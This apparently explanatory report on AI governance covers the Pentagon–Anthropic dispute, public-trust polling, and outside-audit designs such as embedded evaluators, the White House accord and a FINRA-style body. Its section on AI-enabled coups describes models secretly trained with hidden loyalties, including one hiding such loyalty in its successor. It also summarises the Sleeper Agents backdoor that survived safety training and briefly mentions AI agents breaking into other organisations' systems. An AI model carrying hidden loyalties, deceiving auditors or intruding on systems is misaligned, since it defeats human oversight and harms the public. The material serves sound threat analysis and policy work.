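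The government's conduct also gave people reason to distrust it. Its lawyers gave up the claim that Anthropic could tamper with Claude during an operation, and conceded that the technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin wrote that this left only "trust", and the Pentagon said it could not trust a company that had become hostile in the press. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that two judges at the May hearing in Washington suggested this could be enough.

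Lack of trust is a good reason to stop buying something. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors, Amodei had offered to help the military switch, and Lin agreed that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked, so nobody disputed the government's right to what Hirschman calls exit. But the government also used its coercive power to make others leave, which a private customer could not have done. Ending the agreement would have cost Anthropic at most $200 million, while the company's unrebutted estimate was that all the measures together would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

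Anthropic's refusal did little to protect the public either. Within hours of the break, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon. Amodei told his staff that the safeguards in that deal were "safety theater". Whether or not he was right, the decision about surveillance now rested with another company and the same officials. Neither Amodei nor Hegseth should have had the last word. Congress could have settled the matter for every supplier but had not.

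### Using AI to seize power

Company leaders and heads of state might one day want to use AI to stage a coup, which would be worse than surveillance. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought argue that advanced AI could let a very small group take over a country, even an established democracy.

Their argument begins with the fact that nobody can seize power alone. A would-be dictator needs soldiers, officials and technicians, and any of them can refuse. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow failed to take control of the Soviet Union partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. If AI systems could fight, run ministries and break into computers as well as people can, a leader would no longer need these people's cooperation.

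Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three dangers. A leader could openly build AI systems that obey him personally and use them to replace people who might object. Someone could secretly design a model to serve them, so that it behaves normally until they need it. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI much better than anyone else's and use it to plan, persuade and hack.

A head of state is well placed to do the first, because he can order the armed forces to buy obedient systems and justify this as a way to improve efficiency. A developer's chief executive is better placed to do the second, because his company trains the models that armies and ministries use. He could also have the current model help hide the same loyalty in its successor. Either could do the third, and they could work together.

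Hidden loyalties are at least technically plausible. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to write secure code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. The researchers knew what to look for because they had planted the flaw themselves. A Pentagon inspector would not have that advantage. Michael's fear of "hidden biases or backdoors" was therefore reasonable, but it applied to every developer and gave him no reason to single out Anthropic.

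The rest of the argument is more speculative. It depends on AI that can replace soldiers and civil servants in large numbers, and robots that could hold a city do not exist. People might also notice a takeover in progress and switch off the data centres. But waiting for clear evidence would be dangerous, because a successful coup would remove the people who could act on that evidence.

The paper's recommendations constrain both companies and governments. Developers should train models to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders check them for hidden loyalties, and give several independent groups access to the best capabilities. Governments should buy from more than one developer and require military AI to obey the law over any individual. Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons served a similar purpose, since a soldier can refuse an illegal order but a weapon with no human operator can do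 so only if it was built to. Amodei defended the limit mainly on grounds of reliability, however.

### Would open models keep both in check?

Some people conclude that nobody should control the best AI. Baker wrote in September 2026, "I do not want a few humans in control of intelligence." He and others fear that new rules would give frontier developers too much power. One answer is to publish a model's weights so that anyone with suitable computers can run it. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, argued in a 2023 essay, *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, that restricting powerful models to a few approved organisations would dangerously concentrate power.

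Open models do make exit easier. A hospital that runs its own copy does not have to worry that the developer will raise its prices, change the model overnight or cut off access. A government cannot suppress the model by pressuring one company, and independent researchers can study it without asking permission. Olson notes that the heads of Nvidia and Microsoft have embraced such models, which would also keep their companies from depending on a few frontier developers.

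But the Pentagon could download an open model too. If Claude's weights had been public, Anthropic would have had no contract that let it refuse particular uses, and the military could have removed the model's safeguards. Open models shift some power from developers to everyone else, including organisations as powerful as the military.

Everyone else would also receive unequal shares. Even if a citizen with a laptop has the same model weights as a government with a data centre, the government can run a million copies. Olson adds that Chinese start-ups made most of the best open models, so Americans who rely on these models to limit their own government's power depend partly on companies under the Chinese government.

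Nobody can recall a model's weights after publishing them, which matters most for biological weapons. If a model helps one person in ten million to start an epidemic, the other users cannot cancel out the harm by behaving well. The case for publishing weights is therefore strong for models that add little to such dangers and gets weaker as models become more capable. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar suggest competition between several developers that sell wide access. This would spread power less evenly than publishing weights, but would let the developers stop a dangerous user.

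### Is distrust of government a reason not to regulate?

Governments can do harm even without AI laws, though opponents of regulation often cite governments' failures as a reason not to pass them. The Pentagon punished Anthropic under procurement laws that Congress had written to deal with sabotage, and threatened to use the Defense Production Act of 1950. Anthropic would probably have been safer if Congress had passed a law defining what the military may do with AI and require of its suppliers.

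The two rulings show how much such limits depend on their wording. The Pentagon lost under the law that required "an adversary" and won under the one that said "any person". The first law also required the Pentagon to consider less intrusive measures, and Lin relied partly on its failure to do so. People who distrust officials should therefore want narrow definitions, written reasons and judges who can check them. Even City Journal's article, which says that nobody in government can or should work out how to regulate AI, ends by describing a hypothetical industry body with enforcement powers granted by Congress.

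Distrust of government is a better argument against some kinds of regulation than against others. A president has few ways to punish a critic under a law that makes developers publish test results and sets fixed penalties for lying, but many if officials can refuse a licence whenever they judge a model unsafe. If Trump had held that licensing power in February 2026, he could have kept Anthropic's next model from every customer, a far worse threat than losing the military's business.

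But a licensing requirement can stop a dangerous model before its release, which a duty to publish test results cannot do. Legislators who want that protection have to accept some risk that officials will abuse their power. They could reduce the risk by letting officials refuse a licence only on the results of tests chosen in advance, and by giving the developer a quick appeal to a court. The court would have to be willing to question claims about national security. In the Anthropic dispute, one court was willing to question them and the other largely deferred to them.

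## Whom does the public trust with AI?

Most Americans distrust the people who run AI companies, and most doubt that their government will handle AI well. Large majorities still want rules for the companies. These findings conflict less than they seem to, partly because pollsters use "trust" to mean several different things.

### How much do people trust developers?

Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, found in November 2026 that 33 per cent of adults had confidence in the leaders of technology companies. Its standard question asks how much confidence people have in each group "to act in the best interests of the public". Pew Research Center (2026) printed the full question with an earlier survey. The news report *One in three Americans has confidence in tech company leaders, Pew finds* (2026) lists the results for the other groups.

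| Group | Adults with a great deal or a fair amount of confidence |
|---|---|
| The military | 75% |
| Police officers | 71% |
| Religious leaders | 56% |
| Journalists | 52% |
| Business leaders | 38% |
| Technology company leaders | 33% |
| Elected officials | 32% |

Only 4 per cent of the adults Pew asked about technology leaders had a great deal of confidence in them, while 22 per cent had none at all. Pew's contractor interviewed 3,525 adults between 16 and 23 November and put this question to a randomly chosen half of them, 1,754 people. The margin of error for that half is 2.6 percentage points.

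Pew's summary ranks technology leaders last among the groups it asked about, which is inconsistent with the 32 per cent for elected officials. The two groups are effectively tied, because a one-point gap is too small to matter in a survey of this size. Confidence in elected officials was 28 per cent in October 2025 and 33 per cent the year before, so ordinary yearly changes could affect which group comes last.

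"Technology company leaders" also includes the heads of social networks and phone makers. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked specifically about the leaders of AI companies. Three per cent of Americans trusted them a lot, 21 per cent some, 29 per cent not so much and 45 per cent not at all. Quinnipiac interviewed 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September, with a margin of error of 3.5 points, according to Choi's South Korean news report *미국인 81% "혁신보다 AI 안전 우선"* (2026).

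Both surveys show that a large majority is unconvinced by technology leaders, but the 24 per cent for AI leaders can't be compared with the 33 per cent for other technology leaders. Quinnipiac asked about trust in general, while Pew asked about acting in the public's interest, and they offered different answers to choose from. Quinnipiac also did its interviews after a summer of news about AI agents breaking into other organisations' computers.

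A survey that repeats the same question is more useful for judging whether trust has fallen. Gallup (2026) asks Americans each year how much confidence they have in various institutions. The share with "a great deal" or "quite a lot" of confidence in large technology companies fell from 32 per cent in 2020 to 26 per cent in 2022 and 20 per cent in June 2026. Half of that fall came before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so chatbots cannot be the whole explanation.

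In May 2026, CBS News and the polling company YouGov asked 2,064 adults why AI companies encourage people to use AI. According to CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately*, large majorities thought the companies wanted to give themselves more power and to replace human workers. Smaller majorities also thought the companies wanted to make scientific and medical advances and to simplify people's tasks. Many people must therefore distrust some of the companies' motives while believing that others are good.

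People use AI products despite this distrust. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found in February that 49 per cent of adults used chatbots, up from 33 per cent in 2024, and that 20 per cent used them for medical advice. Newsmax's *Quinnipiac Poll* (2026) reports that only 21 per cent of respondents in a March poll said they trusted AI-generated information most or almost all of the time. Some people evidently use chatbots for medical advice without trusting the answers, much as Baier's customers keep buying from a shop they no longer trust.

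### Companies compared with governments

The most direct comparison is a June 2026 poll of 1,002 registered voters. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* reports that 52 per cent thought Big Tech was the greater threat to the country's future and 47 per cent thought big government was. In 2019, 35 per cent chose technology companies and 58 per cent chose the government.

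Big Tech's 5-point lead in 2026 is not certain, because the poll's margin of error is 3 points for each figure and about 6 points for the gap between them. The change since 2019 is much too large to be due to chance. However, Fox has changed its methods. It used only telephone interviews before 2024 and now lets some people answer online. Fewer people also decline to choose, as the two answers added up to 93 per cent in 2019 and 99 per cent in 2026. Among those who did choose, the share naming Big Tech still rose from 38 to 53 per cent. Donald Trump was president in both years, so a change of party in the White House cannot explain the rise.

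Respondents have to choose between two threats, so the question can't identify voters who fear both equally or neither. "Big Tech" and "big government" are also terms that critics use. A voter who dislikes high taxes may name big government without having any view on who should test AI models.

Gallup avoids these problems by asking about each institution separately and in the same words. The results also show how much the answer depends on which part of the government people have in mind and which party they support. The table gives the share of adults with a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in each institution, based on Gallup's interviews with 1,001 adults in June 2026.

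| Institution | All adults | Republicans | Independents | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large technology companies | 20% | 29% | 19% | 13% |
| The presidency | 27% | 74% | 20% | 4% |
| The Supreme Court | 27% | 52% | 26% | 12% |
| Congress | 9% | 14% | 11% | 4% |

Adults overall had more confidence in large technology companies than in Congress, but less than in the presidency. The presidency ranked higher because of Republicans. Among Democrats, 13 per cent had confidence in large technology companies and 4 per cent in the presidency. The gap between Republicans and Democrats was 70 points for the presidency and 16 points for technology companies. The margins of error are larger for each party than for the whole sample, but the 70-point gap far exceeds them.

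Fox News (2026) asked 1,002 registered voters in May how much responsibility different groups should have for regulating AI. Fifty-four per cent said the tech industry should have a great deal, compared with 51 per cent for the federal government and 39 per cent for state governments. Including those who answered "some", the totals were 85 per cent for both the industry and the federal government, and 81 per cent for the states.

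Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, writes that slightly more voters wanted the industry to bear the responsibility. The difference is within the margin of error, and voters could choose both, so many assigned a great deal of responsibility to each. Thinking that someone should have responsibility is also different from trusting them with it. People who think a chemical company should clean up a river it polluted may have a very low opinion of it.

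In December 2025, Fox asked voters whom they "trust most to regulate the development and use of artificial intelligence". The tech industry came first with 28 per cent, followed by state governments with 26, Congress with 24 and the president with 11. Another 11 per cent said that nobody should regulate AI. In total, 61 per cent chose some part of the government, and the industry came first only because Fox split the government into three options.

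Whether Americans appear to prefer federal or state regulation of AI also depends on how the question is worded. In February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, asked which should take the lead. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 52 per cent chose the federal government and 15 per cent the states, while 33 per cent were not sure. In June, the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours regulation, asked 1,007 likely voters about barring states from regulating AI. *The AI Safety Majority* reports that 16 per cent wanted to bar them, half would let states act until Congress passes federal rules, and another 20 per cent would let states set their own rules indefinitely. These results are compatible, because people can want Congress to lead and also want their state to act while Congress does nothing.

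### How little Americans trust Washington

When pollsters first asked Americans in 1958 how often they trusted the government in Washington to do what is right, 73 per cent answered "just about always" or "most of the time". Pew Research Center found that the share had fallen to 17 per cent by September 2025, one of the lowest figures recorded. The share has not been above 30 per cent since 2007.

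Some of this distrust is aimed at whoever is in power. In May 2024, under President Biden, 35 per cent of Democrats and 11 per cent of Republicans trusted Washington. By September 2025, under President Trump, the figures were 9 per cent of Democrats and 26 per cent of Republicans. The overall figure barely moves when the presidency changes parties, because one party's gain roughly offsets the other's loss. Even among supporters of the president's party, fewer than half trust Washington most of the time.

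Congress, which would have to pass any national AI law, is unpopular. In July 2026, 25 per cent of Americans viewed it favourably and 72 per cent unfavourably (Pew Research Center, 2026).

People are no more hopeful when pollsters ask about AI in particular. Two-thirds of adults in the CBS poll thought government policy would certainly or probably fail to ensure that people use AI appropriately. Most Democrats and independents took this view, while Republicans were divided. An Associated Press poll in October found that Americans had little confidence in either party to manage AI, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

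### Why people who distrust the government still want rules

Support for rules is high in every recent poll, but the level depends on the question. *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) describes one of the polls in the table below, in which the survey company Verasight asked 1,690 adults in July 2026 about several proposals. Annenberg asked 1,320 adults in June and July whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI.

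| Poll in 2026 | View | Share who hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | It is very or somewhat important for the US to establish guardrails for AI | 91% |
| Verasight, July | Someone independent should review the most powerful systems before deployment | 89% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | Companies should have to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows AI development | 86% |
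| Verasight, July | The federal government should be able to block a risky system | 80% |
| Fox News, May | Regulation should protect the public first, even if this slows innovation | 80% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June and July | The government has done too little to regulate AI | 68% |

It is easy to agree that guardrails are important, so the first figure is the least informative. Annenberg's question is less likely to prompt automatic agreement, because it offers "too much" and "about the right amount" as equally respectable answers. Only 8 per cent chose "too much". Support for more regulation may be closer to two-thirds than to nine-tenths, but that is still a large majority, including 58 per cent of Republicans and 80 per cent of Democrats.

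Many people must want more regulation while distrusting Washington. Even if all of the 17 per cent who trusted Washington in Pew's survey were among the 68 per cent who told Annenberg that the government had done too little, 51 per cent of the public would still want more regulation from a government they do not usually trust. This is only a rough estimate, because the two surveys were nine months apart.

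Part of the explanation is that the question about Washington covers everything the government does, including taxes and wars. People can think badly of the government in general and still expect it to manage a particular task, such as inspecting slaughterhouses. In the same May poll that asked about AI, 51 per cent of voters had at least some confidence in the federal government to detect and prevent welfare fraud, and 60 per cent had the same confidence in their state government. Part of the difference comes from the scale, because "some" confidence is an easier standard to meet than trusting Washington most of the time.

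Some people distrust the government on AI because they think it has done too little. In Quinnipiac's March poll, three-quarters of Americans said that businesses and the federal government were not doing enough to regulate AI or be transparent about it. Someone who believes this could tell CBS that government policy will not ensure appropriate use because she expects hardly any policy, while still wanting rules.

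It is less clear what kind of rules people want. They may want the government to act as a check on companies. Even people who trust neither can prefer having the two powers watch each other to leaving one unwatched. The finding that 80 per cent would let the federal government block a risky system fits this explanation, since blocking a product is among the strongest powers a regulator can have.

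They may instead want a standard that belongs to neither side. Quinnipiac asked about "independent safety standards" but, as far as its published summary shows, did not name anyone who would write or enforce them. Someone imagining a panel of scientists and someone imagining a federal agency could both answer yes. Verasight's results offer a rough test of whether the difference matters to people. Independent review had 89 per cent support and federal power to block a system had 80 per cent, so most of those who want an independent reviewer would also accept a federal decision. The nine-point gap may not come from distrust of the federal government, because blocking a system is more drastic than reviewing it.

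People are warier of rules that the industry writes. Verasight found that 43 per cent thought such rules were designed mainly to benefit the companies, and only 9 per cent mainly to protect the public. Few people seem to use "independent" to mean independent of the government but close to the industry.

Another possibility is that they want a different government. Democrats have almost no confidence in the current presidency, but they are the most likely to say the government has done too little on AI. They may want rules that a future president would enforce, or a law that would also restrict the current one. This cannot be the main explanation for Republicans, most of whom had confidence in the presidency and still wanted more regulation. They seem simply to want their own side to act.

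Distrust of companies does not fully explain the support for standards either. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 24 per cent of Americans had at least some trust in AI leaders, and 14 per cent either opposed independent standards or had no opinion. At least 10 per cent of Americans therefore trust the leaders and also want standards, which is at least two-fifths of those who trust them. These people may think that good companies need protection from reckless competitors, as some of the companies say.

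A better survey could separate these explanations by asking one random group about standards from a scientific panel, another about standards from a federal agency and a third about standards from the president's appointees. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) varied the wording of its questions and found that majorities in both parties still preferred mandatory standards to a deregulatory approach. This suggests that the preference for rules does not depend on one particular wording, but it does not show whom people want to enforce them.

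Several of these questions mention a downside, which makes the results more convincing, but "even if it slows innovation" is so vague that most people cannot imagine what they would lose. Choi reports that 69 per cent of Quinnipiac's sample thought it important to stay competitive with China, while 81 per cent put safety ahead of innovation. Some of that 81 per cent might change their minds if a particular rule seemed likely to give China the lead. Quinnipiac finished its interviews two days before the companies signed the White House accord, so its results don't measure opinion of that agreement.

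### Trust in other countries

Americans are unusually suspicious of AI companies. The Trust Barometer, an annual international survey by the public relations firm Edelman, found that trust in technology companies fell by 3 percentage points globally going into 2026, according to Semafor. Trust was around 30 points lower in the United States than in China, one of the few countries where it rose, and the gap was even wider for AI companies.

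Semafor attributes China's high figure to tight control of information and limited freedom of the press. Chinese citizens are less likely to read about a company's failures, and may hesitate to criticise a national industry to a stranger. Their answers may still be sincere. Many Chinese people have become much richer during their lifetimes while technology changed, which could make them more optimistic about it.

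A similar pattern appears in a survey by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, which covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025. In emerging economies, 57 per cent of people were willing to trust AI systems, compared with 39 per cent in advanced economies. These figures measure trust in AI systems rather than in the companies that make them, and a person can trust a translation app without knowing who built it. Across all the countries, 70 per cent thought AI needed regulation.

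Pew asked people in 25 countries in the spring of 2025 whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. In the median country, 53 per cent trusted the European Union, 37 per cent the United States and 27 per cent China. Only the European Union had passed a comprehensive AI law, the AI Act, by then, but most people probably knew little about it and were judging the three powers by their general reputations.

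People had somewhat more trust in their own country, with a median of 55 per cent and a range from 89 per cent in India to 22 per cent in Greece. Among Americans, 44 per cent trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively and 47 per cent did not. Later that year, 17 per cent trusted the federal government most of the time. The questions differ, but the gap is further evidence that some people who distrust their government in general still trust it with a particular job.

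### Does public distrust show that developers are untrustworthy?

Polls measure how many people trust AI developers, but not whether the developers deserve it. Most of the 74 per cent of Americans who distrust AI leaders have never read a safety framework, and by O'Neill's standard of well-placed trust, their distrust could be justified or unfair.

The polls also group very different companies together. Quinnipiac asked about "the leaders of AI companies", which includes both Anthropic and xAI, although the Future of Life Institute's experts gave Anthropic a C+ and xAI an F. Well-placed trust would distinguish between them. People who trust all AI companies may be paying as little attention to what each company does as people who trust none.

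Trust and conduct can also move in different directions. Gallup recorded 32 per cent confidence in large technology companies in 2020, when no frontier developer had published a safety framework. By 2026, most of the leading developers had published one, but confidence had fallen to 20 per cent. Gallup's figure therefore did not reflect that developers had become more careful. The decline does not show that publishing the frameworks made people suspicious, since the same years brought scandals over social media and fears about jobs.

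Public opinion is better evidence about things people experience themselves, such as a chatbot's wrong answers. People can also judge some public conduct, such as whether a company has withdrawn a promise, if a journalist or watchdog reports it.

Trust can also rise before it is earned. Pew's figures show that a president's supporters begin to trust the federal government more once he takes office, before they have had much chance to see how well his agencies work. Someone who wants to know whether OpenAI's biosecurity tests are any good would therefore learn more from one competent inspector who had seen them than from the 74 per cent, most of whom know no more about the tests than she does.

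## Can outside checks reduce the need for trust?

An inspector helps the public only if she sees the tests that matter, reports what she finds even when it embarrasses the company, and can get somebody to act on her findings. People still have to trust her, though she may be easier to judge than the company.

### What an outside check has to establish

In 2020, Miles Brundage, who then worked at OpenAI, published *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* with dozens of co-authors. They argued that developers should make verifiable claims, which are statements specific enough for others to weigh the evidence for and against them. Their recommendations included third-party audits, payments to outsiders who discover faults, and records detailed enough for an investigator to reconstruct how a company built a system.

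If a developer says its testers tried 300 times to get a model to explain how to make a nerve agent and failed every time, an auditor can check the claim by repeating the attempts. She can also calculate what the result implies about the model's failure rate. If each attempt had a 1 per cent chance of getting the instructions, 300 failures in a row would happen only about 5 per cent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰), so the true chance is probably below 1 per cent. But at a 1 per cent chance, criminals who made 10,000 attempts would still succeed about 100 times, and they may be more inventive than the testers.

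The auditor also needs enough access. If she can only send questions to the finished model, she cannot learn how well the company protects its weights, what its staff do with unreleased models, or which test results it left out. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance, so that readers can tell a brief audit from a thorough one. The lowest is a time-limited audit of particular systems, and the highest is continuous checking that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Deeper access also increases the risk of leaks, because more people can see the developer's security arrangements.

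Even an auditor who sees everything may keep quiet about a problem if the company chose her, pays her or might hire her next year. If she does report it, the company may ignore the report unless somebody can make it respond.

An outside check can fail because the auditor misses a problem, doesn't report it, or reports it and the developer doesn't fix it. Suppose a developer has a serious security weakness. An auditor has a 60 per cent chance of finding it and, if she does, an 80 per cent chance of reporting it. Her report has a 50 per cent chance of leading to a repair. The audit then has a 24 per cent chance (0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5) of getting the weakness fixed. If better access raised her chance of finding it to 90 per cent, the overall chance would rise to 36 per cent. If a regulator's power to order repairs raised the chance of repair to 90 per cent, the overall chance would rise to 43 per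 cent, even without better access.

The main proposals differ in who controls each of these steps.

| Design | Who pays | Who appoints the checker | What the public sees | Who can punish a developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators whom the developer invites | Donors or the developer | The developer | The evaluators' findings, without sensitive details | Nobody, apart from customers and critics |
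| Industry body under a government agency | Developers, through compulsory fees | The body, within limits the agency sets | The body's rules and penalties | The body, with the agency above it |
| Private audits required by law | Usually the developer | Usually the developer | Whatever the statute requires | A public authority |
| Government evaluation | Taxpayers | The government | Whatever officials release | The European Commission can, but the British institute cannot |

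### Evaluators with a desk inside the company

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) argues that developers should slow down so that safety work can keep up. Most of the plan depends on other companies and on governments, but Anthropic promised to take one step on its own by admitting embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing access inside a developer's organisation.

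Under the terms reported in Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), evaluators would get desks, badges, company computers and permissions similar to those of Anthropic's internal risk teams. They could talk to employees directly and publish their conclusions without the company's editorial control. Anthropic could remove sensitive information from a report, but not a finding merely because it was unfavourable. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, the evaluators should be able to check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents and examine models during training. Altman said OpenAI would adopt the idea too.

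Such evaluators could answer questions that outsiders could not settle in 2026. They might have known when Anthropic's staff first learned of the April break-in and whether OpenAI really stopped training for 11 days. They could also see how often managers overrule staff who want to delay a model.

Amodei compares the evaluators to bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees. But a bank supervisor works for a regulator, and the bank cannot dismiss her. Anthropic chooses its evaluators, and no law prevents it from ending the arrangement. If Anthropic also decides what is sensitive, it could remove a damaging finding for reasons that nobody outside the company can examine.

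Even bank supervisors, who have legal powers, sometimes see a problem and fail to get it fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved findings from its supervisors, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. Evaluators without legal powers would have to rely on publicity, which works only if customers, investors or officials care about what the evaluators publish.

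People who rely on embedded evaluators therefore have to trust both the evaluators and the company's willingness to keep them. But they get evidence that the company did not select, which is much better than a safety report the company wrote about itself.

Amodei does not claim this is enough. Outlook India notes that Anthropic had already argued for giving the government authority to intervene when a model poses significant risks. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, sets out principles for legislation. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei presents them as a minimum and opposes a broad federal ban on state AI laws.

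### Is METR independent enough?

Amodei named the nonprofit METR as an example of a suitable evaluator. Olson reports that sceptics responded by listing METR's many financial and personal ties to Anthropic, and that competitors would find these ties unacceptable. Many AI safety organisations employ former OpenAI or Anthropic staff and accept free use of the companies' models. They also take money from funders who worry about human extinction, so critics suspect them of sharing the outlook of the companies they assess.

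METR's stated policy addresses part of the complaint. The organisation says it is funded by donations and has not taken payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. An evaluator cannot test a model without access to it, so free access is hard to object to in itself. But it gives a company some influence, because an evaluator that loses access can no longer do its work.

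The policy does not cover personal ties. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI, and people who share friends, beliefs and career prospects with a company's staff may give the company the benefit of the doubt even if it doesn't pay them.

METR's published work is some evidence in its favour. It helped document the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, which was highly embarrassing for OpenAI. In 2025 it reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of the company's models sabotaging its work, and criticised some of the reasoning but agreed with the main conclusion. Neither case shows what METR would do if it found something that could stop Anthropic from releasing its most profitable model.

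Few people understand frontier models without having worked for a company that builds them, so excluding everyone with ties to a developer would leave few qualified evaluators. The US government has faced the same problem at its own testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the Trump administration replaced its original choice to lead the centre because he had once worked for Anthropic. Olson reports that some people with Washington connections are thinking of founding their own evaluators. These evaluators might be more independent of Anthropic but perhaps less so of the White House.

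A more practical remedy is to have several evaluators with different funders and backgrounds examine the same company. If an evaluator close to Anthropic and one close to its critics find the same weakness, readers do not have to decide which of them to trust.

### The accord with the White House

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026, promises outside checks at all six. It is a single page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four layers of controls:

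- Each company will monitor its models during training and deployment for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats, and make sure that they do not break into other systems.
- An internal team will check that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
- An "independent external auditor or evaluator" will assess whether the controls are "operating as intended".
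- An independent committee of the board will receive the reports and make sure that the company acts on them.

The signatories also agreed to meet to develop common standards, and accepted that turning these steps into law may eventually make sense.

The weakest part of this design is that the auditor assesses only whether the controls work as the company intends. A developer with undemanding controls would pass as long as they worked as planned. Similarly, outside certification under the chemical industry's Responsible Care program had no discernible effect on emissions.

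Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord neither appoints a common auditor nor specifies a testing method, so six auditors could each use a different method and all reach favourable conclusions. None of the four layers requires a company to publish its audit. The accord also has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), though Trump called it "morally binding". Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive attended the White House meeting but did not sign.

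In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) asks who will audit the auditors. Her company sells AI assessments, so she has a commercial interest in the answer, but accountants faced the same question after Enron collapsed in 2001. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $25 million for auditing the company in 2000 and another $27 million for consulting. Congress responded by creating a board to inspect the auditors of public companies and by banning them from selling many other services to the companies they audit, measures that have no equivalent in the accord.

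By early December, the accord had mainly produced deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials and the six companies met on 3 December. The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim to" have board committees review compliance by then. An auditor may therefore start work a month before the company finishes writing the standards she is meant to check.

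The accord still improves on many earlier promises because it names specific actions that now have dates. It is also an improvement because outsiders can easily find out whether a company has hired an auditor, although it will be much harder for them to learn whether the auditor was any good.

### How FINRA polices stockbrokers

Several people want to give the checker more authority by copying the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that regulates American stockbrokers. Thomas says the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has supervised financial markets through such self-regulatory organisations since 1934.

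The law requires every firm and broker that trades securities for customers to join FINRA. More than 3,000 firms belong to it, and their fees fund most of its budget of about $1.3 billion, which is nearly as large as the SEC's. The SEC sets conditions for FINRA's board, including that most directors come from outside the industry.

FINRA writes detailed rules on matters such as record-keeping, fraud and the treatment of customers, and the SEC can reject them. A minor change takes effect as soon as FINRA publishes it, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse it. A major change needs public comment and SEC approval first, which often takes a few months. FINRA's staff inspect firms and investigate complaints. They can fine a firm, make it repay customers, suspend it or expel it from the business. A firm that objects can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

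This arrangement has most of the features an outside check needs. The rules are specific, inspectors can demand records, and a firm that loses its membership cannot stay in business. Its weakness is independence, since the industry funds it. Kahn reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of favouring brokerage firms over small investors. Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, has said that some large firms find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine of several million dollars than to comply.

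FINRA has also been slow to use new powers. In the first year after it gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted", it labelled none, according to SLCG Economic Consulting, which thought at least 13 deserved the label. SLCG advises lawyers who bring securities cases, so it may be inclined to find fault, but it based its count on public records of complaints and penalties.

### Two proposals for an AI version

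In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an AI standards body modelled on FINRA. Kahn reports that the leading developers would pay for it, and that its board would include independent experts and people from the open-source community. The body would decide which models count as frontier models and test them for safety and security, working with government laboratories on national security. At first, developers would submit models voluntarily, at least 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, the government could make them compulsory for any model on sale in the United States.

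Altman and Musk both called the proposal thoughtful, and David Sacks preferred it to having the government regulate frontier AI directly. Bloomberg reported that the administration was considering creating such a body under the SEC. The accord that companies signed in September did not create one.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, accepted that there were pragmatic reasons to begin with a voluntary scheme but asked for a "clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory one. He also wanted independent audits of whether companies met the body's standards. If developers have a large say in deciding when the tests have proved effective, they can keep finding reasons to wait. A developer can also leave a voluntary scheme just when its model starts to fail the tests. A fixed date for making the scheme mandatory would deal with both problems, especially if Congress set it before anyone knew which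 company would do badly.

Thomas would skip the voluntary stage. Under his plan, Congress would create a new supervising agency and require every developer above certain thresholds to join the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that already includes every major American developer except xAI. The Forum would write the rules, charge fees, and employ staff at market salaries.

Thomas gives the example of a model that scores above a set threshold on a test of biological risk. Its developer would have to run more safety tests and submit the results before release. If the results were inadequate, the developer would have to reduce the risk or withhold the model. If it released the model anyway, the body could suspend the model and fine the company, and the agency could sue if the body did nothing.

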